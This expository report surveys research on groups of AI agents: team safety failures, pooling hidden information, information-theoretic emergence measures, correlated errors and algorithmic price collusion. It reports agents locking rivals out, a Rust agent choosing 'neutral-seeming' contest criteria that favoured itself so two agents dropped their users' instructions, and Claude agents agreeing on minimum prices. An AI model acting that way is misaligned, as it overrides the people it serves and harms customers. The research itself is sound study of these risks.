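Changing an organization's structure made little difference to its business and ethics scores. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, varying the chain of command, the mix of roles and who could email whom. Hierarchies, and organizations in which everyone reported to a central agent, scored slightly lower on both measures. The agents' instructions had a clearer effect. When the researchers told more agents to ignore ethics, ethics scores fell and business scores rose.

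*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the cause lies in which agents take responsibility for the result. Each software team had one project manager and eight coders, and the coders could not message one another. In this version of the sepsis task, 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and it cost $4,000 to treat a patient and $500 to discharge one. The team was told to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, because 95% means catching 27 cases, which costs at least $1,445 per patient. The budget covers treatment for only 14 patients, so a program that stays within it misses at least half the cases.

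Across the five Claude models tested, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams did. The researchers used a language model to check the transcripts for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams generally did these things less often. Once the researchers accounted for all three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points. They attribute the difference to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

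The language model had access to each program's score when it read the transcripts, which could have influenced its judgments, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The statistical adjustment can't prove that the missing tests caused the harm. In the news project, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

Coders that kept to their own assignments weren't necessarily behaving badly. Developers train models to follow instructions closely, and an agent that rewrote its colleagues' files whenever it disagreed could do damage too. The gap arises because no agent's assignment covers the safety of the complete program.

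Reviews by other agents didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Two other measures worked better. In one, the project manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the complete program and let it change any file. In the other, the manager wrote a document of safety requirements before dividing the task. The table shows the increase in the share of sepsis cases caught under each arrangement, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary team.

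| Arrangement | Improvement | Improvement not explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Both | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead seems to work mainly by getting someone to test and repair the program. The document had almost no effect on testing, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made coders more cautious in their own parts of the program. Only the lead and the document together reliably returned sepsis teams to the level of single agents. Together they also brought news teams close to that level for every model except Opus 4.6.

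These measures provide the first two signs of a deliberate choice, which are a prior intention and agents that share it. They also help explain why the 90 consultancies differed so little, because changing the chain of command changes who talks to whom but may still leave nobody responsible for the whole.

Waites argues that institutions can make a group reliable even if its members aren't, as separating duties does in human organizations. The results only partly support this, because ordinary reviews failed. The measures that worked also gave agents a wider view of the task, whereas his system restricts what each agent can see.

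### Facts that only one agent knows

A group can also go wrong because each member keeps an important fact to itself. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, tasks whose right answer appears only when members pool what they know. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two candidates:

| | What each judge knows | What the three know together |
|---|---|---|
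| Candidate A | 2 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 6 strengths, 3 weaknesses |
| Candidate B | 3 strengths, 2 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 6 weaknesses |

All three judges know the same weaknesses of A and the same strengths of B. Each also knows two strengths of A and two weaknesses of B that the others don't. Each judge therefore prefers B, although A is clearly better. A vote can't reveal that the judges are missing information, because they all agree, unlike in the discursive dilemma, where the members' judgments conflict.

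According to team theory, agents that share one objective and can tell one another everything in a few sentences should do as well as a single agent. Anthropic tested this with groups of four Claude agents choosing between two options in scenarios such as hiring and buying property. After a discussion, each agent voted, and the group succeeded if the better option won a majority. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running on Mythos 5 succeeded about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Random voting would have given the better option a majority in 31% of episodes, so for most models the groups did no better, or only slightly better, than chance.

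Models from other developers have the same difficulty. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta on 65 hidden profiles. Groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The best groups, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. On three of the tasks, the researchers also tested people:

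| Correct choices | People | GPT-4.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| After discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| With all the facts from the start | 60.4% | 73.3% |

The AI agents reasoned better than people when they had all the facts, but did worse when they had to get them from one another. To find out where the discussions failed, Li and colleagues made every agent reveal all its facts in the first round. On 18 tasks, this raised the success rate of GPT-4.1 groups from 3.7% to 92.6%, and of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could use the facts once they had them; they had failed because they settled on what everyone already knew and didn't ask what the others might know. Forced disclosure came close to the result that team theory predicts for free communication.

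Human groups have trouble with hidden profiles too. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information. Of the 44 human groups that Sharika and colleagues analysed, 23 chose correctly, but success rates vary a great deal between tasks. The people in these studies had different tasks from Anthropic's scenarios, so a score of 85% on those scenarios doesn't show that Mythos 5 groups are better than human ones.

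The meta-analysis also found that groups decided better when they pooled more of the information that only one member had. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports a correlation of 0.56. But pooling helps people less than it helps AI agents. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of human groups would fail even if they shared everything, because people favour information that fits their initial preference. In Li and colleagues' test, AI groups failed only 2% to 7% of the time when all the information was disclosed.

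The order of discussion also matters. In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40% of human groups found the right answer when they discussed the facts before stating their preferences, but only 7% did when they stated their preferences first. The groups had equivalent members and facts, so most of those that succeeded would have chosen differently if they had stated their preferences first. By the fourth sign, their choices weren't fully deliberate.

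A designer of AI agents can decide in advance that they will share facts and objections before voting. Li and colleagues had agents spend two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts each and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. This raised the success rate of GPT-4.1 groups from 3.7% to 80%. Telling agents to share everything helped less, and longer discussions didn't reliably help. On the three tasks in the table, GPT-4.1 groups did worse after 20 rounds than after 15.

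### Three agents with incompatible instructions

The agents in these experiments shared a goal, but Anthropic also tested agents whose users wanted different results. It asked three agents running on the same model to rewrite one shared program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time, and sorted the outcomes into four kinds. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by withdrawal if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The remaining runs never settled.

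Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't settle. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. This figure overstates how peaceful the newer agents were, because in some Mythos 5 runs one agent first won by force, and the truce came only after it reversed that win.

The three agents had no common goal, so they weren't an AI organization. Each was carrying out a deliberate instruction, but no user had intended the conflict between them. In many of the truces, the agents worked out why they had clashed and asked a human to intervene, which returned the choice to people.

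In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter themselves with a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. The agent assigned Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents gave up their users' instructions. The choice was fairly deliberate for the agents, because they agreed on a rule beforehand and followed it. But it went against what two of the three users had asked for, and nobody had consulted them about the contest. Agents that are better at reaching agreement can therefore make an outcome more deliberate among themselves but less deliberate for the people they work for.

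### Newer models and the prediction of a single mind

The hidden profile and truce results support the first prediction, because in both tests the newest model's agents coordinated much better than those of older models. Shen and colleagues found a similar improvement when they replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5. The table shows how far organizations scored above or below single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

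| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| News | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |

In the consultancy and the sepsis project, the gap nearly closed. The ethics scores of single agents hardly changed, so the newer model improved mainly in how it behaved in an organization. In the news project, single agents and teams became more careful by the same amount, so the gap did not change.

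Srinivasan and colleagues found that the improvement didn't continue steadily. In their sepsis task, teams caught 5 percentage points fewer cases than single agents with Opus 4.1 and 1 point fewer with Sonnet 4.6. The gap was 35 points with Opus 4.6, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 59 with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five. In the news project, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17 points. The agent teams in this study worked differently from those in Shen and colleagues' study, so the two sets of results don't form a single trend. Within each set, though, a small gap on one task didn't guarantee a small gap on another.

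A single agent can catch at most 100% of the sepsis cases, so a gap of 59 points means that Mythos Preview teams missed at least 59% of them on average. A program that kept to the budget would have to miss at least half. These teams may therefore have pursued the cost target quite consistently and neglected the safety target, which would make the result partly planned. The scores alone don't show whether any agent weighed the two targets against each other or whether each coder just finished its part.

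Newer models may have done so well in some tests and so badly in this one because the agents with hidden profiles could talk freely, while the coders in the sepsis teams could not message one another and so had little use for any skill at drawing out what others knew. When Srinivasan and colleagues added a group chat, it closed part of the gap for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, which fits this explanation. They didn't test Mythos 5, the model that pools facts best, so we don't know whether it would also keep to a common standard when its work is divided.

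## Measuring emergence in a group of AI agents

A group can produce a different result from a single agent even if its members hardly affect one another. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, for instance, the agents merged their changes smoothly because they mostly worked apart. It is therefore useful to measure whether a group's members act together, whatever the group's results. One way is to use information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another.

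### Information that exists only in combination

Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Seeing how a fair coin landed gives one bit of information about that coin and none about any other.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, worked out how to divide up the information that several sources give about a target. With two sources, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, and a target *Y*, it has four parts:

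$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Unique}_1 + \text{Unique}_2 + \text{Redundant} + \text{Synergy}$$

Unique information about a target is available from only one source, redundant information is available from either, and synergy is information available only from both together. The standard example of synergy is the exclusive-or of two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The result is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Knowing one bit gives no information about the result, because it still depends on the other bit, but knowing both determines it. If both sources were instead copies of the target, all the information would be redundant, because either source would be enough.

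*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to systems that change over time. It defines a feature of the whole as emergent if it helps predict the system's future in a way that no single part does. One example is a row of bits that changes at random at every step, except that its parity (whether the number of ones is even or odd) tends to stay the same. No single bit helps predict the next step, but the parity of the whole row helps predict its parity at the next step.

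### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for this kind of emergence in AI agents, using a game that psychologists devised for people. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't communicate or see one another's guesses, and they don't know how many are playing.

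In Riedl's example, the target is 55. If all ten agents guess 5, the total is 50, which is too low. If they all move up to 6, the total is 60, which is too high, and they may go back and forth indefinitely. They can reach 55 if five guess 5 and five guess 6, or with some other mixture, but not if they all guess the same number. Two copies that have to split two tasks face the same difficulty.

People can learn to play this game well. *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation* (Roberts and Goldstone, 2011) reports the original experiment, in which every group improved with experience and groups reacted less strongly to feedback as the rounds went on. *The Emergence of Specialized Roles Within Groups* (Goldstone, Andrade-Lotero and colleagues, 2023) suggests that roles form when each member tries to complement what the others are likely to do.

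Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and instructed agents to guess the midpoint of the range still possible given the feedback. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The theory-of-mind prompt used the same characters and added an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them. "Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for reasoning about other minds.

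### Riedl's tests

In each round, Riedl recorded how far each agent's guess was from an equal share of the target. With ten agents and a target of 55, an equal share is 5.5, so a guess of 7 is 1.5 above it. These deviations are the agents' states. Their sum is the group's total error, which is used as the group signal. The main analysis reduces every number to "high" or "low" because a short game gives too little data for finer distinctions.

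The pairwise test measures how much information the present states of two agents jointly provide about their joint state in the next round. It separates the synergy in this information from the unique and redundant parts. A group of ten agents has 45 pairs, and the group's score is the median across them. The test needs no group signal, but it can't detect synergy that appears only among three or more agents.

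The second test, which Rosas and colleagues proposed as a practical criterion, uses the group signal *V* and each agent's state *X*<sub>k</sub>:

$$S = I(V_t;\,V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t};\,V_{t+1})$$

The first term is the information the group signal carries about its own next value. The second is the sum of the information each agent's state carries about that value. A positive score means the signal predicts its next value better than the agents' separate contributions can account for, which is enough to establish emergence in this statistical sense.

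A negative score is inconclusive because the formula subtracts shared information once for each agent. Suppose a group signal has two one-bit parts that persist from round to round. All ten agents carry the first part, while the second, like the exclusive-or, appears only when all their states are combined. The signal then carries two bits about its future. Each agent carries the same one bit about that future, so the formula subtracts ten bits. The score is 2 − 10 = −8, even though the group has one bit of synergy. Subtracting the shared bit only once would give the correct score, 2 − 1 = 1.

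In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) devised corrections that add the overlap back. They tested them on simulated flocks of ten birds and schools of ten real fish, using the centre of the group as the signal. In tightly bound flocks, where the birds moved very similarly, the first correction raised the average score from −1.39 to 0.66. For the fish, the average rose from about zero to 0.98. The full correction also moved the tightly bound flocks above the looser ones that had scored highest before.

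### What the two shuffles rule out

Short records can produce apparent synergy by chance. In the pairwise test, two agents' present states and their joint next state can combine in 16 ways. About 23% of the groups finished before round ten, so their records must lack many of these combinations. Riedl therefore compared each record with shuffled versions of it.

One shuffle randomly reassigns each round's guesses among the agents. This preserves the round's total but removes any consistent roles the agents had. If the real record scores higher than the shuffled ones, the group's structure depends on which agent does what, and can't come only from all the agents' guesses rising and falling together.

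The other shuffle keeps each guess with the agent that made it but changes the order of the guesses. In the version used for the main results, Riedl cut the record into blocks of two rounds and put the blocks in the same random order for all agents. This preserves each agent's usual level of guessing but breaks the links between consecutive blocks. A real score above the shuffled ones therefore can't be due merely to some agents always guessing high and others low, or to the upward bias that short records cause.

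Agents that are all told "too high" may also move together without coordinating. To allow for this, Riedl added a comparison with simple programs that each search for a number independently by halving the range.

### Results under the three prompts

The three prompts led to similar success rates but different patterns of coordination. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

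| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| The same, with another measure of redundancy | 22% | 26% | 12% |
| Practical criterion above zero, p-value | 1.5 × 10<sup>−16</sup> | 6.6 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 0.02 |
| Sets of three agents predict the group's next error, p-value | 0.97 | 0.85 | 3.5 × 10<sup>−14</sup> |

About 5% of groups would be significant by chance, so the pairwise test gives fairly good evidence of synergy under every prompt. The practical criterion gives weaker evidence. Only 3.5% of individual groups scored significantly above their shuffled versions, fewer than chance would produce, so the result depends on pooling all the groups. After correction for bias and time trends, more than a quarter of the groups scored below zero, and the median score was 0.07. For comparison, a signal with two values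 can carry at most one bit about its future.

Riedl has also described both emergence scores as significantly elevated under the theory-of-mind prompt, but the share of groups with significant pairwise synergy was lowest under that prompt. These groups stood out for their alignment. Any three agents' guesses helped predict the group's next error, which wasn't true under the other prompts. However, three agents predicted it no better than the best pair among them, so much of this information was redundant. Agents in these groups also differed from one another more consistently than agents with only personas, who in turn differed more than agents with the plain prompt.

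A stricter analysis gives the theory-of-mind prompt only weak support. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and compared the groups with the simple programs, only theory-of-mind groups showed significant pairwise synergy (p = 0.025), which is modest evidence after so many comparisons. When he compared the same three-level data with time-shuffled records, the plain and persona groups passed and the theory-of-mind groups failed. This reversal suggests that the ranking of the prompts depends on the method.

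Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but each strengthened the other's benefit by 27%. Riedl attributes this to redundancy keeping agents aligned on the target while synergy lets them make different contributions. This analysis uses only the first ten rounds because groups that succeed stop playing and so have less time to develop any pattern. The theory-of-mind prompt's estimated benefit to success through synergy just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

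### Other models and group sizes

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. The table shows how often groups reached the target and how often their agents differed significantly from one another in their usual guesses or in how their guesses changed over time.

| Model | Success: plain | Persona | Theory of mind | Agents differ: plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
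| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 68% | 77% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 77% | 86% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% | 89% | 94% | 97% |

Groups using the smallest model, Llama 8B, rarely succeeded, although their agents nearly always differed from each other. Differences help only if they offset one another, and these groups mostly kept overshooting in one direction and then the other. Personas raised the success rate for all four models. The instruction to think about others raised it by two points for Llama 70B but lowered it for the other three, by 13 points for Qwen3.

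Qwen3's agents often got stuck in their reasoning. An agent that had learned that 8 was too low and 9 too high might reread the instructions repeatedly without concluding that the other agents had changed their guesses. Riedl had to add a line telling agents to repeat their last guess if they had reconsidered it more than once. All these models were old by late 2026, and newer ones may play differently.

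All four models showed pairwise synergy when Riedl pooled their groups. Llama 70B and Qwen3 passed the pooled version of the practical criterion, but Llama 8B and Gemini did not. Gemini's groups nevertheless succeeded most often, and Gemini passed another version of the criterion under the persona and theory-of-mind prompts. A group can therefore do well at a task that requires coordination without getting a clearly positive score.

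In a preliminary experiment with 7,150 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, Riedl varied the number of agents from 3 to 15. Each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%, so a group of fifteen had roughly 37% of the odds of a group of three. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about half, which makes sense because agents lose this game by acting alike. The emergence tests covered only groups of ten, so they don't show how synergy changes with group size.

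### What the scores depend on

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) extends the case for these methods beyond groups of agents. AI researchers also talk of emergence inside a single model and in people's work with AI, usually without a common criterion. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task. This criterion can distinguish between explanations that a success rate can't tell apart. For example, they discuss a study in which people working with an AI did better than they had alone, even on questions that the AI couldn't answer by itself, so they can't simply have been adopting the AI's answers.

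The theory leaves several choices to the researcher, including what counts as a part, what to predict and how far ahead. These choices are fairly natural in the guessing game, but in a software project, an agent's state might be its latest message, the file it is editing or everything in its context window, and each could give a different score.

Researchers also disagree about how to define redundancy, and the definition affects how much synergy they measure. For example, suppose an alarm sounds only if two sensors both trip, and each trips half the time independently of the other. A common definition sets redundancy to the smaller of the amounts of information that the sensors reveal separately, which gives the alarm 0.5 bits of synergy. The method in *An operational information decomposition via synergistic disclosure* (2020) gives 0.31 bits. The two methods agree on the exclusive-or,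 but most real behaviour is less clear-cut. In Riedl's experiment, a different redundancy measure and estimator lowered the share of groups with significant pairwise synergy from 32% to 20%.

A full decomposition is impractical for six or more sources because the number of terms grows so quickly. Researchers studying larger groups have to use pairs, triplets or summary scores. Riedl and Rosas also warn that a pattern in joint behaviour doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it. To find out what causes synergy, an experimenter has to change something and compare the results, as Riedl did with the prompts.

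### Synergy with and without a plan

A system can be emergent in this statistical sense even if its designer understands and intended everything it does, because Rosas and colleagues define emergence by predictive power. Suppose two agents independently label a document urgent or routine, each using the two labels about equally often. The orchestrator has told them beforehand that it will file the document if the labels match and consult a third agent if they differ. Neither label alone gives any information about what happens next, but the two together determine it. This is the exclusive-or again, with a full bit of synergy, even though every step follows a plan the agents knew.

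A group can also produce a pattern that is emergent in Mintzberg and Waters's sense without having synergy. If ten agents all guess 5, then 6, then 5 again, they have no synergy, because any one agent's guess is enough to predict the group's next error. But the pattern is still emergent, because nobody intended them to go back and forth.

Planning can even raise the score. Riedl and Rosas list shared rewards and centralized training among the design choices that increase synergy, and a designer makes both choices before the agents act. They also list letting every agent observe everything as a choice that reduces synergy. This fits the result from team theory that agents with the same complete history can act as a single agent. If every agent knows everything relevant and follows the same plan, any one of them can predict what the group will do, so their information is redundant. An AI organization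 that came close to being a single mind might therefore score low.

A high score is evidence that the agents form a collective rather than a collection of individuals. To classify the outcome as deliberate or emergent in Mintzberg and Waters's sense, an observer also needs evidence of what the agents or their designers intended beforehand. The guessing game provides some of this evidence, because every agent had instructions to help the group reach the target. A group that reached it therefore did what it had set out to do. Nobody assigned the high and low guesses, so the division of roles was emergent, although the theory-of-mind prompt encouraged it. Before guessing 8, one agent given that prompt explained that its guess would cover the lower numbers if others chose 9 or 10. It meant to complement the others but couldn't know whether they meant to do the same.

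The scores also can't show whether the outcome depended on timing, because Riedl's time shuffle rearranges a stored record instead of rerunning the agents in a different order.

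## What happens when many similar agents act fast

The prediction that AI agents will produce unplanned outcomes rests largely on how many there are and how fast they act. Agents also tend to be similar, and those that run on the same model with similar instructions often respond to a situation in the same way. Similarity and speed can each cause problems, and they need different remedies.

Adding more agents is enough to make coordination harder. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, agents merged a smaller share of proposed changes as groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, and the drop was steepest for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

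### Thirty agents and one name

In an early version of that experiment, 30 agents running on the same model came online at the same time. Eighteen of them each created a code branch, a separate line of work, named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where nobody suggested a subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic also asked a group to work together while each agent made something impressive. Over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

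Copies that have to split two tasks between them face the same difficulty, but here the agents had almost unlimited options. Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their model, the software around it and their context. It expects more variety outside the laboratory, where contexts differ and not every agent runs on Claude, but still less than among people.

Similar agents can bring down a system by all making the same mistake at once. Suppose each of 30 agents makes a certain mistake 5% of the time, and the system can absorb up to five such mistakes at once. The average is 1.5 mistakes whether or not the agents are alike. But the system fails about 0.3% of the time if they err independently and 5% of the time if they always err together, when it has all 30 mistakes to deal with.

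Most real groups fall between these extremes. If *p* is the chance of a mistake and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' mistakes, the variance of the number of mistakes among *n* agents is

$$n\,p(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

If the correlation between agents' errors is only 0.1, the variance of their combined error is almost four times as large for 30 agents as it would be if they erred independently, and about 31 times as large for 300. Adding agents therefore protects much less against bad luck when their errors are even slightly correlated.

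### Millions of requests for a few slots

Anthropic also asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote background programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or roughly 20,000 requests for each accepted job. Many of the requests must have been repeats, so this ratio doesn't show what share of the jobs failed.

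A single agent can get more slots by asking more often. Suppose 30 agents each ask once a second and the system fills its slots by picking requests at random. An agent that starts asking 30 times a second makes about half of all requests and gets about half of the slots. If the other 29 do the same, each agent again gets one slot in thirty, but the system now receives 900 requests a second instead of 30, even though no agent intended to flood it. In the earlier queueing example, the backlog grew because problems arrived faster than agents could solve them, but this kind of congestion can occur even if the number of jobs stays the same.

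Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, though it thinks success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. In its version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the others, but all do badly if everyone does. The agents could communicate, but they still settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

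### Sellers that match prices

In markets, similar agents have tended to cooperate at customers' expense. Economists study this with a model called Bertrand competition, in which sellers set prices and buyers favour cheaper sellers. If the products are identical, any seller can win the whole market by charging slightly less than the others, so competition should push the price down almost to cost.

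Anthropic put three to eight agents in such a game, gave them all the same wholesale price, and told each to maximize its own profit. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without a direct channel matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching alone is weak evidence, because competing sellers with equal costs should also end up at the same price. The test for collusion is how far the price stays above the competitive level.

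Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured that distance in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varying the number of sellers and their similarity separately. Most of their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and "patient" agents had instructions to value long-term profits.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
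| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one simple learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model | 21% |

Most differences between the sellers lowered prices, but a difference in model size didn't, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. In this experiment, increasing the number of sellers from three to five nearly restored competition. Anthropic's games had up to eight sellers, so the number at which coordination breaks down may depend on the model and the rules of the game.

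How a seller sets up its agent can also affect prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) compared two setups in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. Agents that saw the full record of past prices, including their rival's, and set a new price every period could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary, mainly of their own profits, and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 periods moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. The setups differed in what the agents saw and what they chose as well as how often they chose, so the result doesn't show that slower decisions lower prices.

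The same study also tested UCB, a simple learning rule that uses no language model and favours prices that have earned well or that it has seldom tried. When two UCB programs competed, prices stayed near the maximum allowed. Against five of the six other learning programs tested, UCB ended up near the competitive price. Two UCB programs probably keep prices high because copies with the same experience keep choosing the same price. Each then learns only what it earns when both charge the same price, and it earns most when that price is high. Similarity can thus keep prices high even if neither program has a plan or any information that it has a rival.

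### Whether the high prices are planned

Language-model agents can write down their plans, so researchers can test whether a plan contributes to high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. The agents were instructed to maximize long-run profit, with no instruction to cooperate or avoid a price war. They could communicate only through their prices. Prices still settled above the competitive level, and sometimes above what a monopolist would charge. In February 2026 the researchers again found high prices with GPT-5.2.

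In every period, each agent wrote plans for its next decision. The researchers returned saved runs to an early period and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Over 3,024 such trials, the next price rose by an average of about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered it by about as much. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes, but this can't explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

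The plans therefore influenced the prices, but the effect was small. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war, so explicit worry about one is at most part of the explanation. Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiments can't identify the mechanism either.

When an agent does write such a plan before setting its price, it shows the first sign of a deliberate choice. The second is mostly missing, because neither agent has told the other its intention or accepted the other's. Each has its own plan and adjusts to what its rival charges, which resembles what Mintzberg and Waters call a consensus strategy. "Tacit plan" fairly describes what each agent does, but the market's price is closer to emergent. The merchants who use the agents may not have intended that price either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant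 to collude with other sellers, it replied that it wouldn't.

Anthropic's agents used a private channel to agree on minimum prices and then applied them, so the outcome was deliberate among the agents rather than emergent. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a similar case from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted, "my pricing coordination worked." *Agentic Copyright* treats this as collusion that arose organically from optimization. Even if nobody told the agent to coordinate prices, it was carrying out a plan when it proposed them to its rivals and then checked the result.

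### The crash of May 2010

Automated trading provides the longest record of machines reacting quickly to one another. The programs were far simpler than today's AI agents, but their history shows what can happen when many programs each follow their own instructions.

On May 6, 2010, the US stock market was already down for the day when it fell by more than another five percent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the first report by the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC. According to the regulators' later account, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. in New York to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index.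 The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buyers' standing orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's safeguard then halted trading in the contract for five seconds, after which the price stabilized and began to recover. The trouble had already spread to individual shares and funds, where more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

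Because the program's sales were tied to volume, its selling could lead to more selling. If other traders exchange 100,000 contracts in a minute, a program that sells 9% of that amount sells 9,000. If fast traders then buy and sell the same contracts among themselves until volume doubles, the program sells 18,000 in the next minute, even though no new buyers have appeared who want to keep the contracts.

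Kirilenko and colleagues examined the records of more than 15,000 trading accounts. The 16 they classified as high-frequency traders had accounted for about 34% of trading volume in the three days before the crash, but never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, so they couldn't have absorbed a 75,000-contract order. Unlike the slower intermediaries, they didn't significantly change their pattern of trading as prices fell, though shortly before the halt they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices dropped further.

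The selling program followed its instructions, and the fastest traders behaved much as they had all week. A crash could happen without any malfunction or any intent to cause one. The crash was clearly an unplanned outcome, but it wasn't an emergent strategy, because that requires a pattern and this was a single event.

It is less clear how much of the fall was due to speed. In the economic theory that Kirilenko and colleagues cite, a large enough order can overwhelm intermediaries, human or machine. Fast trading made prices fall quickly, which left little time for new buyers to arrive. Prices recovered after a five-second halt that didn't replace any of the traders, which suggests that pace mattered. But trading reopened with an auction that collected orders and matched them together, and this rule change may have helped as much as the delay.

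### Price spikes faster than human reactions

Much smaller crashes are common. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson and colleagues, 2012 preprint; work published in 2013) identified 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in share prices between 2006 and 2011. The crashes lasted less than 650 milliseconds and the spikes less than 950, too short for a person to notice and respond before they ended. Johnson and colleagues interpret the events as evidence of an abrupt shift, at these timescales, from a market where people and machines interact to one where only machines do.

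The events were too brief for people to have intervened, but that doesn't show that interaction among machines caused them. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), which compares 2007 and 2008 with 2014 and 2021, raises the possibility that the behaviour of human traders was the cause. A single large order from a person can use up all the offers near the current price and move the price a long way almost instantly.

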